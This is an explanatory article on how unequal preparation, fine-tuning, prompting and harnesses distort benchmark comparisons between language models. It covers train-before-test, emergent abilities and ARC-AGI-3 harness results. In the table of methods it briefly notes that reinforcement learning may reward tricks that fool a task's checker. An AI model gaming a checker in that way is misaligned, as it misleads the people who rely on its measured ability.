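This concerns accuracy per unit of training compute, which is only one kind of progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matches the accuracy of Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of compute to train, but it is much smaller, so it takes far less compute to run and fine-tune. The bias formula is no reason to discount that improvement.

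Developers can prepare models unequally just by choosing which web pages to train on, without adding any instruction data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured how much this helps by training more than 500 models. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to examples from ten benchmarks, nearly all taken from the benchmarks' training sets. They trained on the closest matches, after removing documents that overlapped with the test items. To reach a given accuracy, their models needed about half as much compute as models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong standard selection of web text.

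Some of this advantage was narrow, since the models did best on the targeted benchmarks but were somewhat weaker more broadly. But when the researchers selected documents to resemble 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the baseline on the original ten. Choosing data with benchmarks in mind can therefore raise elicited ability as well as reduce the gap, and a tester who sees only the final score cannot tell the two effects apart.

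### The causal argument and its assumptions

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state the assumptions they would need to conclude that training on the test task caused the newer models' lead. Their causal diagram has four variables: whether a model is newer (N), its pretraining compute (C), how much it has trained on the test task (T) and its accuracy (A). Arrows run from N to the other three, from C to T and A, and from T to A.

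At equal compute, being newer can therefore affect a model's accuracy both indirectly, through T, and directly, through everything else, such as a better architecture or better general training data. Outsiders cannot measure T, partly because nobody knows exactly how much each practice contributes to it, but they can change T by fine-tuning every model on the same data.

The researchers estimated the direct effect from the scores after common training and the indirect effect from how much that training changed each model's score. The indirect effect was 7.1 points on MMLU (standard error 1.8) and 16.8 on GSM8K (3.2). The direct effect was −0.4 points on MMLU (0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (3.2). For the direct effect on GSM8K, two standard errors either side of the estimate is a range of about −6 to +6 points, so newer models could have an advantage of several points and the data would be too noisy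 to detect it.

The conclusion depends on three main assumptions:

1. Common training brings every model to the same level of T. Newer models start with more practice, so this requires the benefit of practice to level off, and the training to be long enough to reach that level.
2. Fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as mixing task data into its pretraining.
3. The effects of compute, date and practice add together. An extra unit of practice must be worth as many points to a newer model as to an older one.

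The researchers support the first assumption by pointing out that the older models did catch up. This argument is partly circular, because they also use the catching up to show that newer models have no other advantage. The older models would also have caught up if they had started with less ability and learned more from the training.

To check the second assumption, they trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time using MMLU scores and 73.9% using GSM8K scores, compared with 50% for guessing. After they fine-tuned the older models on 64,000 examples, these figures fell to 52.2% and 52.5%. The fine-tuned older models therefore resemble newer ones in accuracy per unit of compute. This is fairly weak support, because the classifier had few models to learn from and was not very accurate on MMLU to begin with. The two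 groups could also have similar scores for different reasons.

### Could common training have hidden real differences?

Training on 600,000 mathematics problems three times may have taught the models mathematics as well as the format. Suppose that before this training an older model could score 30% on GSM8K and a newer one 50%, and that the training brought both to 70%. The tie would accurately reflect the models' potential after that much training but misrepresent their ability beforehand. In the bias formula, d would be 40 for the older model and 20 for the newer one.

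The results contain some evidence that the training did not overwhelm every difference between models. If it had, their scores would have bunched together. Instead, scores still rose steadily with compute, and the share of their variation explained by the fitted equation (R²) rose from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU and from 0.90 to 0.96 on GSM8K. Differences due to compute therefore survived, but those due to better training data might be easier to erase, because fine-tuning also supplies data.

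Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ruled out the learning rate as an explanation. They trained the newer models with whichever of five learning rates gave the best MMLU score, and the difference stayed within half a point of zero.

The case is much stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Wang and Heckel describe the MMLU training questions as largely reading comprehension, so they probably taught the older models little about the subjects MMLU covers. The cloze test described earlier also nearly removed the newer models' lead on MMLU without any training. GSM8K has no comparable check, and its training data consisted of mathematics problems, so the older models could have learned the skill that the benchmark tests.

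The term "training on the test task" covers both learning how to lay out an answer and learning how to solve the problem. A newer model that saw many worked mathematics problems in pretraining may have learned either or both. Even if the causal argument is right and practice explains the whole 19-point lead on GSM8K, some of that lead could still be real mathematical ability.

Results on five harder benchmarks show that giving all models the same training does not always remove the newer models' lead. The researchers reused the models they had already fine-tuned, testing the mathematics versions on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of MATH, and the multiple-choice versions on the other four benchmarks.

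| Benchmark | Newer models' lead as released | Lead after common training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 were still significant. The researchers suspect that their training data did not match these tests closely enough. Most of their multiple-choice examples had four options, so the models had little practice with answer letters after D. They tested this explanation for MMLU-Pro by randomly removing six wrong options from each question. The newer models' lead was then 4.9 points before training and 1.6 after it. The lead after training was no longer significant, which supports the explanation.

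For MATH Level 5, they suggest that the benchmark uses more mathematical typesetting than their training data, but they did not test this. The newer models' remaining lead could equally be a real improvement in harder mathematics. The best and worst models differ by only about 16 points on that benchmark, so a lead of 1.3 points is not negligible. Whatever the cause, training on 600,000 mathematics examples did not make newer and older models equal on every mathematics test.

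Training all the models on the same data would not remove another kind of unequal preparation. If a developer has better private task data than the tester can obtain, its models may still have a smaller gap than the others. The July 2024 version of the paper lists this as a limitation.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Unequal preparation also affects comparisons between small and large models. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and the smaller models' results don't predict it. Such sudden jumps worry people who assess risks, because a larger model might unexpectedly acquire a dangerous ability.

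*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in measured ability come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has probability p of getting each token right, and the grader accepts an answer only if all L tokens are correct. If errors are independent, the model's accuracy is p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 raises accuracy from 0.03% to 1%, 8% and 33%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from four to three, two and one. The same steady improvement therefore looks sudden when measured by accuracy but smooth when measured by wrong tokens. The weakest model would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

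"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the choice of measure, using arithmetic problems and four GPT-3 models. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of those reports used one of two all-or-nothing measures: an exact match with the target answer, or whether the correct option had the highest probability.

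For multiple-choice questions they recommend the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer and so gives partial credit. Switching to it removed the jumps they examined in LaMDA, a family of Google models. On MMLU, however, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp improvement with the Brier score, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same for MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that jumps remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation.

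Unfamiliarity with the format can explain why a better measure fails on MMLU. If a model has not learned to connect an answer with its letter, the probabilities it assigns to the four letters contain little information about its knowledge of the subject, and no scoring method can recover that knowledge from them. The results for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag fit this explanation. Scores on both benchmarks jumped suddenly at about 10²² to 10²³ operations when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options with letters, but showed no sudden jump in cloze form.

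If unfamiliarity delays the jump, practice should make it happen at lower compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models on MMLU at several points during fine-tuning. At each point, they estimated the compute at which scores began to rise above chance and fitted a straight line to accuracy against log compute to see how predictable the scores were.

| Training examples | Compute at which scores leave chance | R² of the straight line |
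|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

On MMLU, models without task-specific training began to beat chance at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 examples, they did so at about the scale of Pythia 410M, with less than a twentieth of the compute. On GSM8K, after training on 320,000 examples, scores began to rise at 1.3 × 10²¹ operations instead of 2.2 × 10²², and R² increased from 0.52 to 0.86. Much of the apparent jump on MMLU therefore seems to come from models learning to answer by letter. The earlier start on GSM8K is harder to interpret because the training may also have taught mathematics.

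Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the same effect to make forecasts. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved during its pretraining, all at or near chance on the tasks, and fine-tuned them on different amounts of task data. For each amount they found the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise. (Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting the next token, so it falls as the model improves.) They described the results with the equation

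E(D) = k·(log D)^a + b

Here E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and b are fitted constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in a few-shot prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. The researchers checked these forecasts against larger OpenLLaMA models and found them accurate on all four benchmarks they tried. They could predict the rise in scores using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two. They also forecast that models like LLaMA 2 would start to succeed on a difficult coding benchmark at about 325 billion parameters, but no such model existed to test this.

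These forecasts work whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or helps the model acquire it sooner, and Snell and colleagues leave that question open. The distinction matters for one use they propose, judging the quality of pretraining data. Two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their data, and the second rises above chance on MMLU earlier, which they take as a sign of better data. It could also mean that the second dataset contains more multiple-choice questions, in which case the comparison would have the same bias as the one between Pythia and Qwen.

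### Evidence from newer models

The newest of the 56 models date from June 2024, and current models are far more capable. Developers now routinely train their models on question answering, so gaps in preparation for familiar formats such as MMLU's may have become small and similar across models. Preparation could still differ widely for a new benchmark with an unusual format.

Wang and Heckel studied more recent reasoning models, comparing the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned models led by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then gave all the models the same short course of reinforcement learning, using only one question with a known answer, and the average lead almost disappeared. One known answer can teach very little mathematics, so the objection that common training supplied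 the missing ability is weaker here than for the GSM8K result. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept its lead, which shows that common training can leave a substantial difference between models.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the scores of about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, including the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families, without giving the models any common training. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. Models near that score were presumably well prepared, so their gaps should be small.

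They fitted this upper limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, with periods running up to March 2025. The limit barely moved on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR, but it kept rising on MATH Level 5. It also increased consistently with compute, whereas base models with more compute often scored lower than base models with less. Unequal gaps among the base models would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the quality of their training data.

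The stable limits on four benchmarks agree with the finding that newer models gained little accuracy per unit of compute once preparation was equal. The rising limit in mathematics could reflect better methods, more practice with mathematics problems, or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Neither study gave a broad range of current models the same training, so neither provides an up-to-date figure to compare with the 7 and 19 points from the 56-model study.

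## Choosing how to prepare the models and how much

A tester who suspects that models are scoring below their ability because of a test's format can respond in several ways, from rewriting the prompt to retraining the models. The heavier methods can correct more of the problem, but they usually require more resources and are more likely to teach the ability the test is supposed to measure. The choice also depends on what the tester considers a fair comparison and whether they can train the models.

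### The methods, from lightest to heaviest

The table compares six methods. A harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and budget that a tester gives a model during a test.

| Method | What it can correct | Access and data | Cost | New confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the prompt and parser | Unreadable answers, wrong templates, answers cut short | Saved outputs | Hours of reading, few or no new runs | The repair may suit one model's habits |
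| Few-shot examples | Uncertainty about what the tester wants | A handful of solved examples | Longer prompts on every question | The examples may favour one model or teach a method |
| Automatic prompt search | Poor wording that nobody noticed | Development questions with answers | Hundreds or thousands of extra model calls | The winning prompt may be lucky or contain hints |
| Better harness or larger budget | Lost memory, missing tools, runs that stop too early | Ordinary access to the model | Engineering time; running costs can rise or fall | The harness may do part of the task |
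| SFT | Unfamiliar formats and rarely used skills | Weights and, ideally, thousands of examples | At least one training run per model | Training may teach the content of the test |
| RL | Poor use of ability over several steps | Weights, and problems with a checker | Usually more than SFT, because the model must generate many attempts | Training may teach ability or reward tricks that fool the checker |

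Every tester should repair the prompt and parser first, since rescoring saved outputs takes almost no compute. The repair has to cover all the models. If the tester reads only model A's failures, the new parser will be fitted to A's way of writing answers, and A's score will rise relative to B's even though A's ability hasn't changed.

Examples in a prompt seem to work differently from fine-tuning, rather than as a weaker form of it. Gröger and colleagues compared how each one changes a model's internal state. Fine-tuning with LoRA moved the state in nearly the same direction for every question. The changes caused by worked examples depended more on the question, and the part common to all questions was nearly at right angles to the LoRA change. A model that gains little from examples may therefore still gain from fine-tuning.

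In automatic prompt search, a program generates many candidate prompts, tests them on development questions and builds new candidates from the best. This method works on any model that accepts prompts. A long search can also put useful facts or solution methods into the prompt, which amounts to teaching the model.

SFT needs training examples, and many benchmarks have none. For their study of train-before-test, Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples and models with at most 14 billion parameters. Preparing 61 models for 24 benchmarks at three learning rates still took about 4,400 training runs.

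### Three rules of fairness

Under a same-procedure rule, every model gets the same prompt and harness, or the same training. Other people can easily repeat such a test, but the procedure may happen to suit one model better than the others. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by trying the same three learning rates on every model and keeping, for each model, the rate that did best on separate validation questions.

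A same-effort rule gives every model an equal budget for finding a good set-up, such as two days of an engineer's time or $1,000 of computing. The result depends on the unit, because equal spending buys more attempts with a cheap model, while equal numbers of tokens favour a model that reasons briefly. Budgets can also be hard to keep to. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks of abstract puzzles and games, caps each run at $10,000 under its testing policy, but the runs it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

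A best-result rule compares the highest score anyone has found for each model. It fits questions about what is possible, but people make more attempts with popular models, which can raise those models' best scores. Each best score is also only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the difference between two best scores can be larger or smaller than the true difference.

In this invented example, each rule picks a different winner.

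| Model | Same prompt and harness | After $1,000 of tuning each | Best score found by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **60** | 62 | 64 |
| B | 55 | **70** | 72 |
| C | 40 | 58 | **78** |

Suppose the common prompt resembles model A's training data, model B responds well to a little tuning, and model C's developer spent $50,000 on a harness. A company that wants to use a model with that prompt tomorrow should choose A. If it has $1,000 to spend on tuning, it should choose B. A government worried about what a well-funded group could do should look at C.

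### Taking the best of several set-ups

A tester can apply the best-result rule systematically by scoring each model under a fixed list of protocols and keeping the highest score. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter base model, calls this max-over-protocols evaluation. The researchers scored saved versions of the model by comparing the probabilities of candidate answers, by few-shot prompting and by zero-shot prompting, and kept the best result on each benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the protocol that gave the highest score changed during training. A tester who used only one protocol could have mistaken a change in how the model responded to it for a change in programming ability.

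Gu and colleagues recommend doing the same with two protocols, by keeping the better of the letter and cloze scores. *No Second Run* takes the maximum only for versions of its own model and uses specified protocols to compare different models.

Taking a maximum also rewards luck. Suppose a model has the same true accuracy p in m set-ups, and each measured score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The expected best score is

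p + c·σ

where c is about 0.56 for two set-ups, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. On 400 questions at 50% accuracy, σ is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400), or 2.5 percentage points. The best of ten scores would be 3.8 points too high on average, and the best of two would be 1.4 points too high. A model tested in ten ways would gain 2.4 points on an equally good model tested in two.

The real inflation is usually smaller, because the set-ups are tested on the same questions and make some of the same errors. Testers can limit the inflation by trying the same number of set-ups on every model, or remove it by using half of the questions to choose each model's set-up and the other half to measure the score they report. Splitting the questions this way also works for automatic prompt search.

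### How the amount of training can change the winner

With SFT or RL, the tester also has to decide how much training to give. *No Second Run* describes a way to compare models across different amounts. The researchers fine-tune the models on the same data, score them at several points and fit a line to each model's results:

s(N) = b + k·log₁₀(N ÷ N₀)

Here s is the score after N units of training data, N₀ is the amount at the first scored point, b is the score at that point, and k is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in data. The fit leaves out the score before any fine-tuning. Rearranging the equation gives the amount of data a model needs to reach a target score s*:

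N* = N₀·10^((s* − b) ÷ k)

To take another invented example, suppose model A starts at 60 and gains 4 points with each tenfold increase in data, while model B starts at 50 and gains 10. With ten times the initial data, A still leads by 64 to 60. With a hundred times, B leads by 70 to 68. B overtakes A at about 46 times the initial data, but a tester who tried only one amount would not know this. *No Second Run* reports that a model with a lower initial score can overtake a higher-scoring one after enough fine-tuning.

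The ranking of saved versions of the report's own model also changed after fine-tuning. In one group of 13, the version that scored best before fine-tuning (61.41) came third afterwards (66.22), and the version that had been sixth (60.76) came first (66.83). The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 in that group and 0.44 in a later group of ten.

These reversals are weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. Many of the differences are below one point, and the researchers fine-tuned each version only once. The scores before and after fine-tuning also came from different sets of benchmarks, so some versions may have changed rank because the tests changed. The fine-tuning data contained 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions, which is closer to general post-training than to a short introduction to one test's format.

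Testers who train models should score them after at least three amounts of training. If the models' ranking changes, they should report the amount of training at which it changes.

### Models that outsiders cannot train

Many of the strongest models are closed, so outsiders can send them requests but cannot get their weights. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the tester may not know exactly what the service does and cannot apply the same procedure to another company's model. Comparing a fine-tuned open model with a prompted closed one also breaks the same-procedure rule. Testers adapt closed models mainly by changing the harness.

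ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can affect scores. ARC Prize's benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. A model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) investigates why the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 13.3% on the benchmark's public games. After each action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

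OpenAI turned on two settings in its API, the interface other programs use to access its models. One kept the model's private reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarised old history instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, so the official harness had put the model in an unfamiliar situation.

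François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that he accepts general API settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that are made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers' models creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

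A specialised harness can raise scores much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 95.35% from GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with more reasoning and kept the higher score, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt. The model had now scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.4% on the same games with the same weights. Chollet's rule would probably exclude the last figure, because the harness supplies a method for solving the games.

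Teams with an open model can change both the model and the system around it. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system that uses the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and records confirmed and rejected rules in files. Frieder compressed the model to fit limited hardware, and one selected entry for each benchmark used weights from further RL. The best entry scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, and Frieder concluded that no single component was responsible. Because this score measures the whole system, it cannot rank Qwen against another model unless someone prepares the other model the same way.

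### Why ARC Prize keeps a standard harness

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, in which the model decides what to write in its notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each developer designed for its own models, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize gives two reasons for keeping the Standard harness. It allows a like-for-like comparison across developers, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness, since it provides all the necessary information. The adapter is used separately to measure how well a model performs with the features built for it. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize also tries to give people and AI systems the same procedure, so that none of them benefits from extra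 information or strategy.

In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached this score with a provider adapter. When ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% with the adapter and 62.7% in the Standard harness.

The choice of harness could decide which model scores higher. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, about 2 points below GPT-6.2. If changing the harness can move one model's score by 36 points, it could easily reverse a 2-point lead.

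Mixing harnesses can also exaggerate progress. The same list has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the 99.95% figure to announce that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

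The fairness of the Standard harness depends on whether managing one's own notes is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize thinks it is, and its harness measures that directly. For someone who wants to know how well a model infers the rules of a game, having the model lose its reasoning after every move adds an extra task demand. Models that rely more on retained reasoning will have larger elicitation gaps, and giving every model the same harness will not remove that difference. ARC Prize publishes both scores, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

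### Budgets, small harness effects and chance

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts, so it works as a rough token budget. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on unpublished games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
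| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 points with the adapter, where scores were already close to 100% and more reasoning could add little. So a budget that seems sufficient in one harness can be far too small in another.

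The Standard run cost about $50,000 with no reasoning but $26,000 at maximum effort. The adapter runs cost between $17,000 and $23,000. On the games that the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

ARC Prize runs each set-up only once. Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps of 36 to 80 points at all six reasoning levels, but it could help explain why the model did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. Another possibility is that a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps. One run at each level is not enough to tell these explanations apart, or to rank models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

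Harness effects can also be small. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in five harnesses on 150 tasks that involved sorting scattered records, such as meeting notes and design proposals, into folders. The models' average scores spanned about 27 points, while the average effect of each harness was below one point.

An average across models can hide larger effects on individual models. GPT-6.1 Sol came first in every harness, with scores from 80.9 to 83.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 52.5 and 57.9. It beat Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash by 0.6 points in a harness called Pi but trailed it by 3.8 points in DeepSeek's harness.

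Ou and colleagues also ran each task only once per system, so we can't tell from their scores how much of these differences is chance. Suppose a system's score on a single task typically varies by 15 points between runs. The average over 150 tasks would then vary by 15 ÷ √150, or about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 1.7. On that assumption, Haiku's lead of 0.6 points could easily be chance, but its deficit of 3.8 would probably be real. Testers can measure this variation by repeating a few runs in each harness before they decide whether the harness matters.

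The two benchmarks probably differ so much because their harnesses treat a model's memory differently. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to learn over a long series of actions, but the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each one. The InfoOrgBench tasks involve only a few dozen short files, and at least one of the five harnesses keeps the full history, including the reasoning. Changing a harness is likely to matter most when it withholds something the task requires.

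### From the claim to the preparation

Testers should first decide what they want to claim, then use the lightest preparation that can support that claim. The cases below assume they have already fixed the prompt and parser.

1. If the claim is that a model will work well in a particular product, test it with the product's own prompts, tools and budget. Train it only if the product will use a trained version.
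2. If the claim is that one model is better than another as released, give both the same harness and the same few-shot examples. For closed models, repeat the test with each developer's general-purpose settings. If the order changes, the claim holds only for the set-up in which it was true.
3. If the claim is that one model has more of an ability than another, the tester needs to make their elicitation gaps similar. For open models, give both the same light SFT, or RL if there are no example answers. For closed models, spend equal effort on prompts and harnesses, and treat a narrow lead as undecided.
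4. If the claim is that one model will be better after further training, train both on data like the data the user will have. Use the amount the user plans to use, along with a smaller and a larger amount.
5. If the claim is that a model cannot do something, a low score after light preparation is not enough. Try every method that a capable and motivated user could afford, and use the best result found.

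## Fine-tuning every model on the same examples before testing

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same data to show that unequal preparation was distorting comparisons between them. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, turned the idea into a general test procedure called train-before-test and applied it to 24 benchmarks. The model rankings were then much more consistent across benchmarks than under direct evaluation. Consistent rankings can still be wrong, so the reason for the increased agreement matters.

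### The procedure

Each benchmark needs three separate sets of questions: a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the fine-tuned model, and a test set for the final score. Zhang and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Divide the data. If a benchmark had no validation set, they randomly set aside 20% of its training questions. They used at most 50,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.
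2. Train every model on the same examples. Each model went through the training set five times (five epochs). The researchers did this separately with three learning rates: 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the best value can differ between models.
3. Choose a version using the validation set. For each model, they kept the saved version, or checkpoint, with the highest validation score. They also prepared instruction-tuned models both with and without a chat template and kept whichever worked better.
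4. Score the chosen version on the test set, with no worked examples in the prompt.

When training did not improve a model, the researchers reported its original score. This was rare and mostly affected models with fewer than 500 million parameters, which scored close to chance both before and after training.

The researchers used LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added values and leaves the original weights alone. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product:

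W′ = W + (α ÷ r)·B·A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. This study uses r = 8, so A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Training so few values saves memory, but it does not guarantee that a model learns only the format of the task.

The study covered 61 models from six families, ranging from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to Qwen models with 14 billion. Keeping one version of each model for each of the 24 benchmarks gave 1,464 fine-tuned models. The benchmarks tested language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. The model chooses from a fixed set of answers in all of them except GSM8K and NQ-Open (a set of factual questions), which require it to write an answer.

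### Measuring agreement with Kendall's τ

To find out whether two benchmarks rank models alike, Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares the two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, D, B. Both put A above the other three and C above D, so they agree on four of the six pairs of models. They disagree on B and C and on B and D. Kendall's τ is therefore (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

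If there are no ties, two benchmarks rank a share (1 + τ) ÷ 2 of the model pairs in the same order. In the example, this is 67%, or four of the six pairs.

### How much the rankings came to agree

The 24 benchmarks form 276 pairs. The average τ across these pairs was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 under train-before-test, and agreement increased for 274 of them. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Disagreements therefore fell by half, from about 440 of the 1,830 possible model pairs to about 220.

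Under direct evaluation, even benchmarks on the same subject often gave different model rankings. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but the τ between them was 0.55 before training and 0.84 after. NQ-Open had the largest change, with its average agreement with the other benchmarks rising from 0.23 to 0.74.

The result holds up under several changes to the analysis. Zhang and colleagues published an earlier version in July 2025 without the search over learning rates, and its averages were almost the same.

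| Analysis | Average τ, direct evaluation | Average τ, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| July 2025 version, fixed training settings | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Only benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Statistically insignificant differences counted as ties | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Putting five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the average from 0.52 to 0.61. This was a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning, and it took far fewer resources.

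The last row of the table suggests that some of the original disagreement was due to chance. Two benchmarks can order a pair of models differently when the models' scores are too close for the tests to separate. Counting such pairs as ties reduces the gain from 0.24 to 0.19. It also shows that some benchmarks agreed less after training. The τ between SciQ, a set of science questions, and ARC-Challenge fell from 0.74 to 0.50, possibly because the fine-tuned models scored so close together on SciQ that many of them tied.

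### Perplexity and a single underlying factor

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is calculated from the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better. Because models divide text into tokens differently, Zhang and colleagues used bits per byte, a closely related measure that adjusts for the length of the text in bytes rather than tokens.

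They tested the models on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of research papers. All the text dated from 2025, after the models' release, so none of the models could have trained on it. They left out the Gemma models because the evaluation program measured their perplexity unreliably.

Under direct evaluation, the average τ between a perplexity ranking and a benchmark ranking was 0.48. It rose to 0.74 when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on training data for each benchmark and each collection of text. Pretraining teaches models to predict text, so a model that predicts it better should generally have more ability to draw on. The higher τ is some evidence that benchmark scores reflect this general ability more closely when models are first trained on the same examples.

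The researchers also used principal component analysis to look for a common cause behind the scores. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. If each model had a single level of ability and every benchmark score rose linearly with it, this combination would explain 100% of the variance. It explained 70% under direct evaluation and 86% after common training. Among the Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%.

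A model's value on this factor generally increases with its pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller factors in direct evaluation may reflect how much each model had practiced particular tasks. The makeup of the main factor is less clear. Zhang's blog post about the study, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, lists data quality, architecture and training methods as possible contributors alongside compute.

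### Does agreement make the rankings correct?

The benchmarks could agree because each now measures its own subject better, or because they all measure something else, such as model size.

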